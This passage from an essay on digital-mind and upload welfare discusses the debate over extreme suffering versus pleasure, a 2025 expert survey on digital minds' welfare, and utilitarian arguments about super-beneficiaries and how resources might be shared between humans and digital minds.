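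Shulman replies that we know too little about extreme pleasure to trust our judgement. In the comments on his post, he suggests that someone who had experienced both extremes would be less inclined to think suffering matters more. Vinding answers that most of us have not felt the worst suffering either. He also cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports many states of unusual bliss and still denies that pleasure is a positive good. An upload could test Shulman's suggestion by spending an hour at each extreme and then returning to her usual mood to compare them. But this would require torturing her for an hour, and other people would not have to accept her verdict.

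Someone who accepts Vinding's view has no reason to oppose mood edits as such. Vinding would value few things more than an edit that took a miserable upload from −10 to neutral. But he expects competition to make such relief less common, because intense suffering motivated our ancestors and might motivate workers too.

### What experts expect

Nobody knows what share of uploads would be badly off, but experts have answered a related question about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They asked participants to rate the expected net collective welfare of all digital minds in existence ten years after the first, from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral)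 to 7 (strongly positive). The 52 who answered gave a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4.

Twenty percent of the experts thought a negative outcome was more likely. That is a share of experts, not of minds, so we can't compare it with the limit of 1 in 11. Some of the optimists expected digital minds to be able to modify themselves, or ask for changes, to avoid bad experiences. Pessimists mentioned painful training, monotonous work and users who didn't realise that a program could suffer.

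Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would come from machine learning, by 2040 at the latest, so their forecast is not about uploads. When asked which kind of digital mind would come first, the experts gave brain simulations a median chance of only 15%. Caviola and Saad also warn that people who consider digital minds important were probably more likely to take part.

The questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), also asks what share of digital minds' welfare will come from minds that each have "a welfare capacity greater than 1,000 humans". The most common answer was 0%, the median was 7.5% and the mean was 23.1%. Sceptics doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years or would make money from them, and some doubted that "1,000 times" meant anything when applied to welfare capacity.

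The survey also calls these minds super-beneficiaries, but it uses a different test from Shulman and Bostrom's. A small mind that lives happily on almost no power would pass their test but not the survey's. A million copies of Ines would together have a huge capacity for welfare, but no single copy would count as a super-beneficiary. Experts could therefore give low answers to this question and still expect a very large total. On the same assumption about machine learning, the median expert expected digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans within ten years.

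In a post about the results, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad call the sceptics' reasons "underwhelming". They think that if digital minds exist, there will more likely than not be super-beneficiaries, and they expect these to account for most of digital minds' welfare.

### More uploads or happier ones

For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare, an edit that makes uploads happier strengthens the case for creating more of them. Suppose a city has 1,000 uploads, each with a welfare of +1, and enough spare hardware for another 1,000. Editing the existing residents to +5 would add 4,000 to the total without using the spare hardware, while filling that hardware with unedited uploads would add only 1,000. But the new uploads could have the edit too. They would then add 5,000, which makes the case for creating them five times as strong as it was without the edit.

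Editing uploads to enjoy life more could change whether it is better to create them. If one new upload in ten turns out badly and scores −10, while the rest score +1, each adds −0.1 on average, so it would be better not to create them. If the edit raises the rest to +5, each adds 3.5 on average, so it would be better to create them.

None of this would persuade someone who agrees with the philosopher Jan Narveson that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Such a person would edit the existing residents, if they wanted it, and leave the spare hardware empty. Shulman and Bostrom reject the strict form of this view, partly because it would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Some intermediate views don't require us to create happy people but do require us to keep the future's total welfare above zero. If the city already had one resident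 at −10 whom nobody could help, someone with such a view might want to create enough good lives to offset hers, which would take ten new uploads at +1 each or two at +5. Vinding would say that creating them does nothing to help her.

Designed minds that need little hardware to be happy could also weaken the case for uploads in particular. If a designed mind could get 50 units of welfare from hardware that gives an edited upload 5, a total utilitarian would give the hardware to the designed mind. Shulman argued that if a civilisation devoted a substantial part of its resources to hedonium, everyone else's pleasure would hardly affect the total. People who want a future full of uploads therefore need a reason besides pleasure, for example that uploads would continue the lives, loves and projects of particular humans.

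### What unedited humans could still claim

An upload who is cheerful whatever happens gains little from a better virtual flat, while a human who is cold or ill might gain a lot from the same money. If we compare only comforts, the upload's cheerfulness weakens her claim relative to the human's. But the money could also keep the upload running for longer. If it buys 120 times as many months of life for her as for the human, and she enjoys each month five times as much, a total utilitarian would count the benefit as 600 times as large. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism implies giving everything to super-beneficiaries, minds that gain far more from resources than humans do, and letting humanity die out once humans are no longer useful.

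Ordinary political principles could also leave humans badly off. If every mind, human or digital, received the same basic income, rapid copying could make the payment too small to feed a human. If every mind had a vote, humans would soon be a tiny minority of voters. Shulman and Bostrom think it may be fair to limit copying, or to make a mind share one vote with its copies, because we would probably impose such rules on humans who could duplicate themselves.

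Shulman and Bostrom propose that super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. The super-beneficiaries would lose almost nothing. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, which they expect digital minds to make possible, humans would have as much as the whole world has today. A strict utilitarian would find the split hard to justify, but it is a sensible compromise for anyone unsure which moral theory is right.

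The arrangement would also have to last, and a digital majority could vote to take back the 0.01% left to humans. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider designing new minds to support it. They worry that this resembles engineering a child to suit her parents, but they note that a designer has to give a new mind some preferences and that there may be no natural default. This defence doesn't apply to uploads, who arrive with preferences of their own. Ines had opinions about sharing before she was scanned, so an engineer who wanted her to be generous to humans would have to persuade her or overwrite those opinions.
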